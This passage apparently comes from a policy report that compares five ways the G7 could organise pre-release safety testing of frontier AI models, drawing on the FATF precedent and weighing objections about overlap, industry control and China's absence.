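Other governments need more than the test result. A model this good at hacking may also find flaws in software that hospitals and banks already use. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that the June order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm such flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies take part voluntarily, which Senator Mark Warner said would put the banking system at risk. An Italian hospital would need the repairs before release day as much as an American one would, so each arrangement also has to share information about the flaws and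 repairs with other governments.

#### Common report

The developer chooses an evaluator, perhaps Irregular, and testing can start almost immediately if the two already have a contract. The evaluator gets whatever access the developer offers. After testing, it fills in a form that all seven governments have approved. The governments might receive the completed form a few days before release or see it when the public does. Only the developer decides whether to delay release, although the US government could still restrict the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

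This option is closest to what companies already do, and the White House Accord leaves room for it. Zuckerberg's view that each company should take responsibility for its own products also fits this option. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. A competitor would have the skill and motive to find faults, but it would also see a rival's product early and might exaggerate what it found.

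The G7 would have to agree only once, on the form. However, a clear form doesn't make a weak test any better, and a developer that wanted a good result could still choose an undemanding evaluator.

#### Shared testing

The developer calls CAISI, which tells its partners the same day. CAISI runs the model on its own simulated network, and UK AISI runs it on a different simulated network, perhaps with a design from Germany's BSI. By about day 16 they exchange full logs and send them to the other members. Each government accepts the data and draws its own conclusions, as governments do with chemical test data under the OECD's system. No institute can delay the release, but the developer would find it hard to dismiss the same finding from two of them.

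No G7 government has publicly proposed the whole arrangement. Shamir and Khullar counted joint research on evaluating capabilities among the easiest things for the G7 to do. Macron said at Évian that "our relevant agencies must first cooperate", though he was talking about security in general. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common evaluation framework that builds on existing ones.

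The speed of testing depends on Washington. If UK AISI had to wait 17 days for access, as it did in September, its test would start on day 18. That would leave about nine working days before release, fewer than the developer alone would need to reply.

#### High-level group

The developer notifies the country holding the G7 presidency (the United States in 2027). Senior officials from the seven countries meet online, decide which institutes should take part, and ask the developer for access. A joint team could probably start in the second week. The main advantage is that central banks, cybersecurity agencies and foreign ministries would all hear the result on the same day. The group could not stop a release, but a request for delay from seven governments would carry more weight than one from a single institute.

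The French proposal is the nearest thing to this, though Canada's stability board might have done more.

Under the G7's consensus rule, any member could block a test of one of its own companies. The members could reverse the rule and agree that a test goes ahead unless all seven oppose it. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes this way. The United States would probably not accept this rule for American models, since it has rejected a much weaker version of the group. As a milder solution, the members could agree each year which results from a developer's own tests automatically trigger a joint test, so that officials need not negotiate over every model.

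#### US-led body

Under Hassabis's plan, the developer gives the model to the standards body, whose staff test it with federal agencies and the National Laboratories. Nobody has to negotiate with six other governments, so nearly all the available time goes into testing. The other G7 members learn only what the body or the US government chooses to tell them.

Under Hassabis's proposal, only the developer could delay a release at first. Once the tests became mandatory, a model that failed them could not enter the American market. Amodei's federal agency would have the power to block failed models from the start. This arrangement is the only one of the five that would itself give the tester power over an American release. But Hassabis's rule covers only the American market, so a developer could in principle sell a failed model in Japan. The allies would therefore want the rule to cover exports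 too.

If SAFA did the testing instead, a body the developers founded would decide what counted as a good result, and no government would have a right to see the results. A company could also ignore a bad result unless the members had agreed to penalties.

The other six governments have reason to worry about relying on Washington. Macron called the June restrictions "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Japan Today reports that he also argued nobody would buy American AI if it could disappear at any moment. Test results would be of little use to the other governments if they couldn't get them when relations with Washington were bad.

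#### New organisation

If the organisation already existed, the developer would notify it on the first day and its permanent staff could start at once. They would report to every member at the same time, and the annual change of G7 presidency would not interrupt their work. Members would have to settle in the founding agreement whether to vote on tests or leave those decisions to the staff.

Under Belfield's plan, national regulators could eventually decide whether to allow a release. The international agency would check that the American regulator had done its job, but the United States would make the decision. A stronger organisation could have its own veto, though the United States seems very unlikely to agree to that. The consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed would be easier to set up, because developers and evaluators could join without a treaty.

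### How they compare

| | Common report | Shared testing | High-level group | US-led body | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Starts within days | Starts within days if Washington lets partners in | A week or more, and one member can block it | Starts within days once the body exists | Quick once running, but years to found |
| **Expertise** | Depends on the evaluator chosen | High in Britain and the US, thinner elsewhere | Can draw on every member's institute | High if it can match industry pay | Would have to recruit from existing institutes |
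| **Access** | Whatever the developer offers | Deep for the home institute, uncertain for the rest | Needs the developer's and Washington's consent | Deep for Americans, secondhand for allies | Depends on the founding agreement |
| **Independence** | Weak | Free of company money, but exposed to governments | Free of company money, but exposed to diplomacy | Weak if companies run it, better with federal oversight | Potentially the strongest |
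| **Cost to governments** | Very low | Moderate, mainly more money for CAISI | Moderate, plus officials' time | Low if companies pay | Highest |
| **Legitimacy outside the G7** | Low | Moderate | Fairly low | Low unless allies have seats | Highest if membership is open |
| **Survival if the US stays out** | Yes, if developers cooperate | In part, led by UK AISI | Not as a G7 group | Only as an industry body | Possible, but without assured access to American models |

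Shared testing and a US-led body do best on speed and expertise, and would use many of the same American specialists. They differ in who else sees the evidence. With shared testing, a British team might catch a mistake in an American test. If an American body did all the work, the other six governments would receive a conclusion they could not check. In return, they might get a body with the power to stop a release, which no group of institutes would have.

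The common report is the weakest arrangement for independence, but it is cheap, and the same form would be useful under any of the others. A new organisation looks best for legitimacy and independence. But it would probably need a budget at least as large as UK AISI's, and it wouldn't help with models due for release in the next few years.

None of the arrangements guarantees the other six governments access to American models without Washington's consent. The Paris Call shows how small a voluntary alternative might be. When BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, six governments had signed the call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only Canada and France belong to the G7. BetaKit also counts ten companies as signatories, more than the earlier press account did, but Google and Meta are not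 among them.

Governments can also make testing a condition of doing business. Australia plans to do this but has not yet decided which models its rule would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). If the six G7 members other than the United States made this demand together, a developer would have to choose between testing and losing several large markets. An American order against foreign testers could still obstruct the testing, but the developer would have a strong commercial reason to lobby against it.

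### How the Financial Action Task Force became permanent

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best precedent for turning a summit promise into a lasting body. G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering. Eight other countries and the European Commission joined them, bringing it to 16 members. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should identify their customers.

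The task force had no treaty, and its members renewed its mandate for fixed periods until 2019, when their ministers made it open-ended. Its small secretariat sits at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, although the task force is not part of the OECD. The OECD could permanently host a G7 testing group in the same way, and its work on the Hiroshima reports makes it well suited to do so.

A new AI group could begin in much the same way. Ministers could give it one year to complete a narrow task, such as writing the common report form. They could renew its mandate if the result was useful. They could also invite countries with relevant expertise from the start, such as Australia and South Korea, which already have institutes in the Network.

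The task force, however, sets standards for governments rather than investigating money laundering itself. Experts from member countries visit one another to check whether the laws work. An AI equivalent would examine each country's testing system to check whether its institute gets enough time with new models, keeps proper records and passes on warnings, but it wouldn't run cyber tests itself. The precedent therefore supports a high-level group with an OECD secretariat more than it supports an international testing laboratory.

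Enforcement was also slow. The task force published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, 11 years after the summit. The list had an effect because banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, which costs that country money. The G7 would need a comparable penalty for countries that test badly, and Belfield's limits on chips are one candidate. Those limits might worry a country that imports its chips, but probably not the United States, which is the most important country for frontier testing. The task force did not have this problem because the United States supported it from the beginning.

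### Objections

#### The Network already exists

A new group would overlap with the Network and need mostly the same specialists. A new organisation would have the same problems on a larger scale, unless governments built it from the Network, as Belfield suggests.

The objection is weaker if the high-level group sticks to two jobs the Network can't do, commissioning tests and alerting seven central banks, and leaves methods to the Network. The overlap would then be small. If the group started writing its own guidance on how to test AI agents, it would be repeating the Network's work with fewer countries.

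The same criticism applies to the companies, because they already have the Frontier Model Forum. According to 李, a person involved with that forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating a new body.

#### The companies would control the tests

SAFA would decide which models need assessment and who is qualified to audit them. Meta and many developers of open models were likely to fall outside the first round, and some in the industry feared that the standards would shut out competitors. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they could look like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out.

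Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because they were paid by the firms they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. That helps only if the public governors stay independent, and Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that these governors' conflicts of interest can change over time.

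Finding independent people would also be difficult. The possible scientific advisers for SAFA included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, though it is unclear whether anyone had approached her. METR would presumably want accreditation, so she could end up advising the body that grants it. The G7 could avoid this by leaving accreditation to public institutes, whoever pays for the tests. It should also insist that allied governments see the full results, because board seats would be of little use to them if only the American members received more than a summary.

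#### China and other countries would be outside

China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. A G7 scheme would leave out China, which has the strongest developers after the United States. Amodei's coalition would also exclude China from trade in chips, which would make it harder to ask Chinese companies for early access to their models.

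Hassabis's body would test Chinese models too, but the only reason ITPro gave for a foreign developer to submit a model is that it would have to pass the body's tests to enter the American market. A Chinese company with no American customers could ignore the body. G7 institutes can test Chinese open-weight models once they are public, but a warning then comes too late to stop the release.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that testing would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Eastland and Cook report that when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, David Sacks said the United States was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. A 30-day test would delay a release by at most a month, and the developer could work on its next model during the test. UK AISI's cyber tests found American developers several months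 ahead, so they could wait a month without losing their lead, though the delay would matter more if the gap kept shrinking.

China's absence matters less for the first tests than for later agreements. The G7 can learn to test American and European models without Beijing, and it would gain little by telling Chinese officials how to defeat those models' safeguards. But no G7 arrangement could assure governments that a Chinese developer had tested its own model properly. G7 governments would need at least a separate channel with China for warnings about escaped agents and serious software flaws, which can cause damage in any country. Other non-members, such as India, would want those warnings too.
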